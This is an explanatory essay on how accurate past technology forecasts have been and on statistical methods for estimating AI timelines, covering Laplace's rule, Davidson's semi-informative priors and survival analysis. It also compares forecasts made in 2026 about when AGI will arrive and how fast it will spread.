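Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, found the record more encouraging. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people can't predict that far ahead. So he commissioned Arb Research, a small consulting group, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction books, essays and interviews. The table gives the results for predictions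 at least thirty years ahead, from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or a near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on telephone screens. Clarke thought in 1960 that fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from the sea before the end of the century. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), Gavin Leech of Arb concludes that the writers weren't great at prediction "but weren't terrible either".

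Karnofsky notes that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and looks separately at whether they were overconfident. He thinks today's forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than these writers' casual remarks, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them. But he argues that even a 50% chance of being right would be enough to take the forecasts seriously.

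Arb's figures are weak evidence about dates, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb usually assumed the same time horizon as in the writer's dated predictions. The scores also depend on who gives them. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to score predictions from one of Asimov's articles, and its scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

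Luu scored well-known futurists from Wikipedia's list much more harshly. He rated 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions as accurate, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 7% of Ray Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's admirers claim 86% for the same list. Luu's main criticism is that Kurzweil assumes rapid growth will continue almost everywhere and overstates the evidence to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that by 2011 medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so in 15 years his forecast date had moved 18 years later.

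A separate project asked volunteers to score predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They rated about as many of the predictions due in 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they found slightly more than 10% of these impossible to decide. Among the predictions due in 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Despite the undecided cases, the drop in accuracy between the ten-year and twenty-year predictions is informative because the same forecaster made both sets using the same method.

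Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly about what counts as a good score. The economist Bryan Caplan gets 100% from Luu because he mostly bets against other people's bold predictions. Other forecasters may score lower because their predictions are bolder. Karnofsky is right that getting half of a set of difficult predictions correct takes some insight. But someone who has stopped saving for retirement needs the forecast date to be right, and Karnofsky's figures give little reason to expect that.

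Luu also thinks that accurate forecasters know their subjects deeply, and he rates the programmer Steve Yegge's predictions as 50% accurate. He admits that he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, so this comparison may be biased. An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way. Technical experts did at best slightly better than other people, and specialists in the technology concerned did no better than other experts.

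### Technologies that came early

Forecasters have also badly underestimated how fast a technology would spread. In 2009 the world had about 23 GW of solar power, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency says its scenarios show what would happen under particular policies and are not forecasts, but many people used them as forecasts.

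Experts made a similar mistake about solar power, whose cost fell much faster than they projected. In 2022 Rupert Way and three colleagues at Oxford examined 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, and 15% a year cuts it by 80%.

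Solar power grew more slowly than optimists expected in 1979, then faster than cautious projections made in 2009. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000. The country reached about 6%, mostly from dams and burning wood.

Several recent advances in AI came earlier than forecast. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that computers would need about ten more years to beat a top professional. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a test of problems from school math competitions, on which the best AI system scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a Google model scored 50% in June 2022. The same forecasters were too optimistic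 about progress in stopping image recognition systems from being fooled by small, deliberate changes to a picture.

Forecasts of AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score by 2025, and the median AI expert gave it 8.6%. Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress than most people, had given it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

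People remember these cases because they were surprising, so they are no more representative than the famous failures. A tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus gives a more balanced picture, because the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI in 2019, with prizes for accurate forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

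Overall, the forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. But the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests, and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every possible answer as equally likely, but the forecasts as a whole scored worse than the website's usual ones.

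Prieto doubts that all these measures are informative about AI. Some of the computing questions, for example, concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for work other than AI. Most of the answers also came before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The results still suggest that laboratory advances in AI can arrive earlier than forecast while its effects on business arrive on time or late.

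### How often forecasts are late

The table compares the main sets of technology forecasts that looked more than about ten years ahead.

| Set | Number scored | What counted as right | Share not right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti, military | 81 | A working version existed, with partial credit | 24% |
| Albright, Kahn and Wiener's list | 100 | Judges thought it had arrived by 2000 | About 55% |
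| Arb, three writers | 389 | Scorers thought it correct | 56% |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 63% |
| Mullins, RAND's 1964 study | 61 | The same | 82% |
| Fye and colleagues, over ten years ahead | Part of about 300 | The same | 86% |

The last three figures include events that came too early. If about 10% of Mullins's technology forecasts failed for that reason, as in the full set, about 53% were too optimistic. That is close to the results for Kahn and Wiener and for the three writers. But Mullins's rule counts a twenty-year forecast as correct even if the event came up to six years late, so the share that missed the due date itself must be higher.

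A reasonable estimate is that about 60% of technologies forecast for ten to thirty years ahead miss their due date, including those that never arrive. The figure could easily be 40% or 80%, because it depends heavily on how strictly people score the forecasts. The sets are also not fully independent, because two of them include forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and most of the forecasts come from Americans writing between the 1960s and the 1990s, who shared many hopes about space and nuclear power.

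The rate is probably lower for computing and information technology. It was about 20% in Albright's study, and the comparable military forecasts fell 13% short of a perfect score. Those figures mostly concern particular devices and uses, such as satellite broadcasts. Forecasts of transformative AI are about a technology's effects on society, and Wise found that people predicted such effects significantly less accurately than they predicted the technologies themselves.

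## Statistical models of how long the wait lasts

Judging by the scored sets, about 60% of technologies forecast ten to thirty years ahead miss their due date. That figure is little help in estimating how much longer the wait will last once the date has passed. The technology might be nearly ready, or the forecasters might have misunderstood the problem. How a miss should change the expected wait depends on what people believed about the technology's hazard rate, which is its chance of arriving in a given year if it hasn't arrived already.

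### A constant hazard

If a technology has the same known chance of arriving each year until it arrives, a missed date doesn't change the expected remaining wait. This is why a technology that depends on a lucky discovery can always look 30 years away. But nobody knows the yearly chance for a technology that has never existed, so a long wait should lower people's estimate of it.

### Laplace's rule

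The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to learn from repeated trials when you start out knowing nothing. Suppose the technology has the same chance *p* of arriving each year, and that before the first year you consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* years without arrival, high values of *p* have become hard to believe, and the average of those that remain is

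∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance for the next year is therefore 50% at the start, 10% after 8 years and 1% after 98. The chance of waiting at least another *m* years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls to one half when m = n + 1. After 50 years of failure, you should think it as likely as not that the wait will last another 51.

The average remaining wait is infinite under this rule, because values of *p* close to zero always keep some weight. Under Lindy's law, a related idea, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on signals from alien civilisations, assumes that expected remaining life is a fixed multiple of present age. It shows that lifetimes then follow a power law, in which a few last far longer than the rest.

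Laplace's rule lowers the estimated chance of arrival after a missed date, but it starts with a 50% chance of arrival in the first year. Few people would give a new and ambitious technology odds that high.

### The right method or a missing piece

Forecasters who expect a technology soon usually have a reason, such as a method that is working well. They may be right about the method, or it may lack something essential that nobody has thought of. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the method is right, in which case the average wait is 3 years, and a 30% chance that something is missing, in which case it is 30 years. Within each possibility the hazard is constant, so the waits follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The expected wait at the start is

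0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 30 = 11.1 years

Most of this comes from the possibility the forecaster considers unlikely. The median wait is only 3.3 years, so the forecaster can truthfully say the technology will probably arrive within four years.

Now suppose that six years pass without it. If the method is right, the chance of waiting this long was e^(−6/3), or 0.135. If something is missing, it was e^(−6/30), or 0.819. Multiplying each by its starting weight gives

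right method: 0.7 × 0.135 = 0.095

missing piece: 0.3 × 0.819 = 0.246

The chance that something is missing has risen to 0.246 / (0.095 + 0.246), or about 72%. The expected remaining wait is now

0.278 × 3 + 0.722 × 30 = 22.5 years

Six years of waiting have doubled the expected wait.

| Years without arrival | Chance that something is missing | Chance of arrival in the next year | Expected remaining wait |
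|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 21% | 11.1 years |
| 3 | 51% | 15% | 16.9 years |
| 6 | 72% | 10% | 22.5 years |
| 12 | 94% | 5% | 28.4 years |

The technology's prospects look worse because the quick outcome would probably have happened by now, not because the technology has become any harder. The statistician Frank Proschan proved in 1963 that mixing constant hazards always produces a falling hazard, as *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) explains. The expected wait grows even for a forecaster who starts out more confident. Someone who began 90% sure of the method would have expected to wait 5.7 years, and after six years would expect to wait another 13.9.

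This calculation uses only the fact that the technology has not arrived, but progress during the wait is also evidence. Suppose researchers had an 80% chance of passing a certain milestone during the six years if the method is right, and a 20% chance if something is missing. If they passed it, multiplying the two weights above by these chances gives 0.076 and 0.049, so the chance that something is missing falls to 39% and the expected remaining wait falls to 13.6 years. If they did not, the chance that something is missing is 91% and the expected remaining wait is 27.6 years.

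Even with the milestone, the expected wait is longer than the original 11.1 years. To bring it back to 11.1, the milestone would have to be about six times as likely with the right method as without it. Much of what people call progress is weaker evidence than that. The 1954 translation demonstration, for example, would have worked just as well whether or not its rules could extend to ordinary Russian, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate much.

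Progress can also raise the hazard itself if the work consists of steps that each bring completion closer. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a mixture in which one part has a constant hazard and the other a rising one. The combined hazard falls at first and rises later. An outsider who sees only that nothing has arrived can't tell whether the hazard is constant or rising, so the wait can be discouraging for years even if researchers are getting closer.

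### Davidson's estimate for AGI

The most thorough attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI is Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any person, at no greater cost, and asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

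The count starts in 1956 because AI research is usually dated to a summer workshop held at Dartmouth College that year. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16 years, but it also implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

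Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's 50% with a much lower chance of success in the first year, which he called the first-trial probability. If this is 1/N, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

where *v* controls how quickly failure changes the estimate. A small *v* suits someone who is very unsure how hard AGI is, and a large one suits someone who has seen many similar projects. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years, and the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures is

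m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's preferred N = 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

The result depends mostly on N. To choose it, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
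| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, he listed 11 successes that had taken a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, which he tried to allow for with the estimate of 1/300. He set the limit at 1/100 because a higher figure, applied to everything scientists are working on, would predict an implausible number of great inventions each decade. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

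The starting date makes much less difference, because a few more decades of failure are not very surprising when success always looked unlikely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the count in 2000 raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it only to about 3%, if ancient years count for less because technology advanced so slowly then.

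### Counting effort instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year when a few dozen do, so Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in total research to date as one trial. He used percentages because later research usually achieves less per person than earlier work, and because he was unsure how many times more effort AGI would need.

He assumed that an ordinary field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and that AI research was growing by about 11%. At those rates AI packs about two and a half ordinary years of progress into each calendar year. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160, and the next 16 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly

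40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8%

Faster growth increases both the number of past failures and the number of future chances to succeed, so two and a half times as many trials only doubles the estimated probability of success.

He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system. From 1956 to 2020, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion, and he expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. He assumed that the most expensive training run by then would cost $100 million in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, passed the cautious figure about two years after he chose it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training it had cost more than $100 million.

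| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computing is high partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a late start, when researchers could first afford about as much computing as a human brain does. Earlier failures hardly count because, on this view, nobody had a serious chance before then.

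He combined all three methods, with a 10% starting chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His range for 2036 was 1% to 18%.

If someone in 1956 had given equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 for AGI, the failures up to 2020 would have shifted those weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%. The most optimistic view loses most of its weight, while the most pessimistic gains only moderately. Davidson concluded that decades of failure give little reason to put the chance of AGI near zero, though they do cast doubt on claims that it is almost certain to come soon. Anyone who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought from the beginning that it would take centuries.

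Some of the 16 years have now passed. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would be left.

These figures are far below almost every current forecast, mainly because the isolated person knows nothing about what AI can do. In 2021, leaving out that evidence made the near-term estimates too high, as Davidson acknowledged, because AI was clearly not about to do everyone's work. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The missing evidence now mostly points to an earlier date, so 4.6% is a poor estimate of the actual chance. The report is still useful for showing how much current forecasts depend on that evidence.

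### What the reviewers objected to

The *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists its reviewers as the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern.

Davidson, in his reply to Hájek and Strasser, discussed the objection that research is not a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. AGI could not have arrived in 1957, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tested a version of his model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chance of success begins near zero and rises, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model.

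The two models agree only because neither assumes anything about how many steps remain. If three independent problems had each resisted 64 years of work, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, but there would be only a 0.8% chance that all three would be. Davidson thought independence too strong an assumption, since problems in the same field are usually related. But the example shows that a forecast can depend more on what remains to be done than on how long people have been trying.

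Another reviewer thought the report dealt too lightly with change over time, because each breakthrough should alter the estimates, and a hostile government or a war could too. The reviewer also didn't want to reduce such deep uncertainty to one probability, because a single number hides how little anyone knows and can lead to a different decision.

Suppose a saver has five forecasts that seem equally credible, and in four of them AI makes savings unnecessary before the saver retires. Saving needlessly reduces happiness by 1 unit, and retiring without needed savings reduces it by 3. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from saving and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from not saving, so someone who goes by the average stops saving. The reviewer prefers a rule that minimizes the worst regret under any forecast, weighted by that forecast's credibility. Under this rule, the saver compares a regret of 1 with a regret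 of 3 and keeps saving. The saver would stop only if the late forecast were less than a third as credible as each of the others. This caution can lead to larger total losses for someone who faces many such choices, but most people retire only once.

Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with those that make readers hunt for them, and he apparently put this report in the second group. If you begin by assuming, say, a 10% chance of success in the first twenty years, it makes almost no difference whether each trial lasts a month or a decade. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, therefore overstated the problem by calling the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" is. The more serious problem is that the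 10% has to be estimated from reference classes with little data.

### Putting unfinished cases into the estimate

Better reference classes would need a record of how late many technologies were, including those that have not yet arrived. In 1958 the American statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published what became the standard method for such records. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Unlike a single average hazard, it allows the chance of arrival to change as the delay grows.

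In a hypothetical set of eight technologies, five arrived 2, 5, 8, 15 and 30 years after their due dates, and the other three are still missing and now 6, 20 and 50 years overdue. For each arrival, the method counts the technologies known to be still missing just before that length of delay, calculates the share that remained missing just after it, and multiplies these shares together.

| Years overdue | Known to be waiting | Share still missing after this arrival | Running estimate of the share missing |
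|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 8 | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 15 | 4 | 3/4 | 45% |
| 30 | 2 | 1/2 | 22.5% |

Between years 5 and 8, the number of technologies still waiting drops from seven to five. One of the two arrived in year 5. The other is now 6 years overdue, so it counts as missing in years 2 and 5, but nobody knows yet whether it will still be missing in year 8. It is therefore left out of the calculation by year 8, without being counted as an arrival or a failure.

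The median delay is 15 years on this estimate, compared with 8 years if you leave out the three unfinished cases. The table also implies that an estimated 1 − 22.5/60, or about 63%, of the technologies still missing after ten years arrive by year 30.

Eight cases are far too few to rely on. The usual margin of error around the 45% figure runs from about 10% to 80%, and the last step in the table depends on two technologies. The method also assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as others that had waited as long. That assumption fails if its developers have given up, as most countries did with breeder reactors.

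### Why four late cases give no base rate

Fusion power, cheap nuclear electricity, machine translation and human-level AI can't supply the data for a table like this one. Strauss gave no date for cheap electricity. The other three were still missing 40 years after their due dates, so the method would give 100% as the share of technologies that are at least 40 years late. The result would be the same if only one forecast in a thousand were that far off, because these cases were selected for being late.

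A method called delayed entry partly corrects for this. If a technology must be at least 20 years late to make the list, its first 20 overdue years contain no information, since it could not have arrived during them and still be listed. Only the years after that count. Machine translation arrived about 30 years after passing the 20-year mark. Fusion is 31 years past that mark by Bhabha's date and human-level AI is 26 years past it by Simon's, and neither has arrived. That is one arrival in a combined 87 years, or about 1% a year.

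Even this figure is probably too low, because people soon stop citing a technology as a missed forecast if it arrived 25 years late and then worked well, while one that still hasn't arrived stays famous. A single arrival is also too little data to estimate a precise rate by any method.

A usable base rate would require a list of forecasts made before the results were known, such as Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for 2000, and the year each innovation arrived. The data would show that drugs to control appetite arrived about 20 years late and that human hibernation still had not arrived 26 years after the forecast date.

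## Whether today's AI resembles the technologies that came late

Fusion, cheap nuclear power and machine translation are good guides to AI only if AI shares the features that made them late. About 60% of older technology forecasts missed their dates. Comparing features can't establish how often AI forecasts will miss theirs, but it can suggest whether the share should be higher or lower than 60%, and what a delay would look like.

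### The forecasts in late 2026

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, forecast two kinds of AI. An AI company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would do better relying on AI alone than employing the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating" AI would beat the best human experts at virtually every task.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who is one of Lifland's co-authors, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower change. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had just joined OpenAI's board. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records a forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

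| Forecaster | What would arrive, and when | Level of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | First working product, inside an AI company |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI, 35–65% before 2028 | First working product |
| Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, 1 in 3 by November 2027 | Laboratory demonstration at least |
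| Hassabis | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | First working product |
| Erdil | Full automation, with a median of 2040 | Probably a large change in the economy |

Patel's summary does not define full automation. If Erdil means that machines will be doing nearly all work, his is the only date in the table for a large change in the economy, which is the date a retirement saver needs. The other forecasts are about what an AI could do, so Lifland could be right about 2027 and Erdil about 2040. But Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about the next few years. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will become better than any human expert before 2029 through a rapid cycle of self-improvement, and Erdil gives about 20%.

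The AI Futures Project's date depends heavily on one estimate. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is consistent with 2^0.8 = 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

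Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be, because much of the data comes from one company over a short period.

The group's dates have moved a good deal. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to take over all the programming at an AI company in late 2029. He had moved this date to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, and the large change came three months later.

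Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he thought AI was about 30 years from doing everything a remote worker can do, which implies roughly 2055. His median for full automation is now 15 years earlier. AI differs from fusion in this respect, because the expected date of a fusion plant moved later for many years. But a forecast that can move so far on a few months of evidence can also move back.

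### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. They distinguish the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into a product, people's adoption of the product, and the slower diffusion through the economy as organisations adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't speed up diffusion. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, a language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. People who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters, and software tailored to each person would be a later adaptation.

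Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and institutions have good reasons to go slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could pass every test on the AI Futures Project's schedule but be adopted so slowly that people would still need retirement savings.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is even more doubtful about fast change. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that software usually takes at least 20 years to spread widely, and that technologies reshape the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. For example, Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and a free version called Linux appeared in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt Linux until 2012.

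On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached about driverless cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, though he thinks many readers in 2018 considered him very pessimistic.

Brooks mostly predicts that something will not happen before a certain year, so he is right if it comes late or never. For instance, he predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the largest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he already counts this prediction as correct, because Waymo would have to expand about fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Predictions like these are good evidence against the companies' dates, but they can't show how late the technology will be.

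They also mostly concern machines that move about in the world. Brooks made a good forecast that a big new idea in AI would come in 2023 at the earliest, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and more than 500 times in the next eight.

The best measurements of slow economic change from AI come from a McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI for at least one function, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, and only about 6% credited it with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to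 reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported that it had.

However, profit is a poor measure of economic change. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition will push down prices and customers will get most of the benefit. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, which suggests how large this effect can be. The survey also ended in early June 2026, before the models that did so well in mathematics that autumn. It is good evidence that AI had not transformed most businesses by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how quickly it could.

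A more basic objection is that an AI that could take over a whole job might fit into a company as a new employee does. Businesses adopt ordinary tools slowly because people have to learn them and rearrange their work around them. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, Linux's slow progress is a bad precedent, because people had to install Linux and retrain the staff themselves.

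Narayanan replies that software engineering has already tested this. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, such as deciding what to build. This seems right about today's AI, but today's AI can't do the whole job, so the case theahura has in mind is still untested.

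The economist Tyler Cowen thinks one person with AI agents can probably now do the work of a whole think tank, but he believes that people at Anthropic who expect society to rebuild everything within a year or two are "very, very, very wrong". Even an AI that could do any job would have to wait for courts, legislatures and customers. These might move faster if a competitor or a foreign government had already gone ahead, but there are no past cases from which to estimate this effect.

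### What AI has that the late technologies lacked

More than a billion people already use AI, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is much faster than Brooks's twenty-year rule for software. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that 55.9% of the US businesses in its sample bought an AI product in September. Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than most firms, so the national share is probably lower.

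No customer has ever paid for electricity from fusion, and commercial breeder reactors never arrived. AI companies can earn money and learn from customers while they work on something better, so they depend less on continued funding from Congress or a parent company.

Machine translation had a working product by 1964, and expert systems saved some companies money in the 1980s, but neither led directly to the larger technology that people expected. Today's AI also has products and customers, which make it unlikely to turn out to be useless but don't show that it will soon do everyone's work.

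AI's rate of progress is stronger evidence that it differs from the technologies that came late. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. None of the late technologies went from failing a difficult test to a nearly perfect score in fourteen months.

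Fusion experiments improved far more than that by one measure, but there is still no fusion power station. A rising score is informative only if a high score means the job is nearly done. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI tests often don't meet this condition, because success in an exam is a poor guide to usefulness at work. Bar-Hillel gave a similar warning about the last fifth of translation.

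In mathematics, at least, the tests did predict useful work. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had wanted for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within a week of releasing it. But a computer can check every line of a formal proof, so an AI can practise by itself and learn at once whether it succeeded. A manager or a nurse may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, if they ever do. The mathematical results therefore suggest fast progress wherever answers are easy to check, but they are weaker evidence about other jobs.

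AI developers can also try things much more often than reactor engineers could. One company checks a coding model for improvement every five hours and releases the new version if it is better, according to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). At that rate, a company could test almost 50,000 versions in the 28 years between ITER's founding agreement and its planned start. The trials aren't equivalent, since each version is a small adjustment and ITER is an entire machine, but mistakes in AI are far cheaper to find and fix.

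AI also doesn't depend on one large facility. Several companies in the United States and China train leading models, and if one fails, the others can continue. But they all depend on heavy spending. Matthews notes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that AI companies are on track to invest $650–700 billion in infrastructure in 2026. After adjusting for inflation, that is more than eight times what ERDA's planners wanted for 21 years of fusion research. A lack of money is not holding AI back now, but a fall in investment could slow all the companies at once.

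### Can AI speed up its own development?

Early and late forecasters disagree mostly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Better AI would find improvements faster, and those improvements would make it better still. Erdil calls the extreme version a "software-only singularity", in which AI gets vastly better without more chips or new data from the world. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

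The outcome depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that AI takes six months to double in research ability, and that each doubling after that takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take

6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) = 27 months

If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, because the easy improvements have gone, ten doublings take

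6 × (1.25¹⁰ − 1) / (1.25 − 1) = 200 months

or almost 17 years. The first six months are identical in both cases. Even an exact measurement of how fast AI research is going today could therefore leave forecasters more than a decade apart. A speedup that stayed at 1.7 would shorten a 14-year wait only to about eight years. To get transformative AI in two or three years, the speedup has to keep growing.

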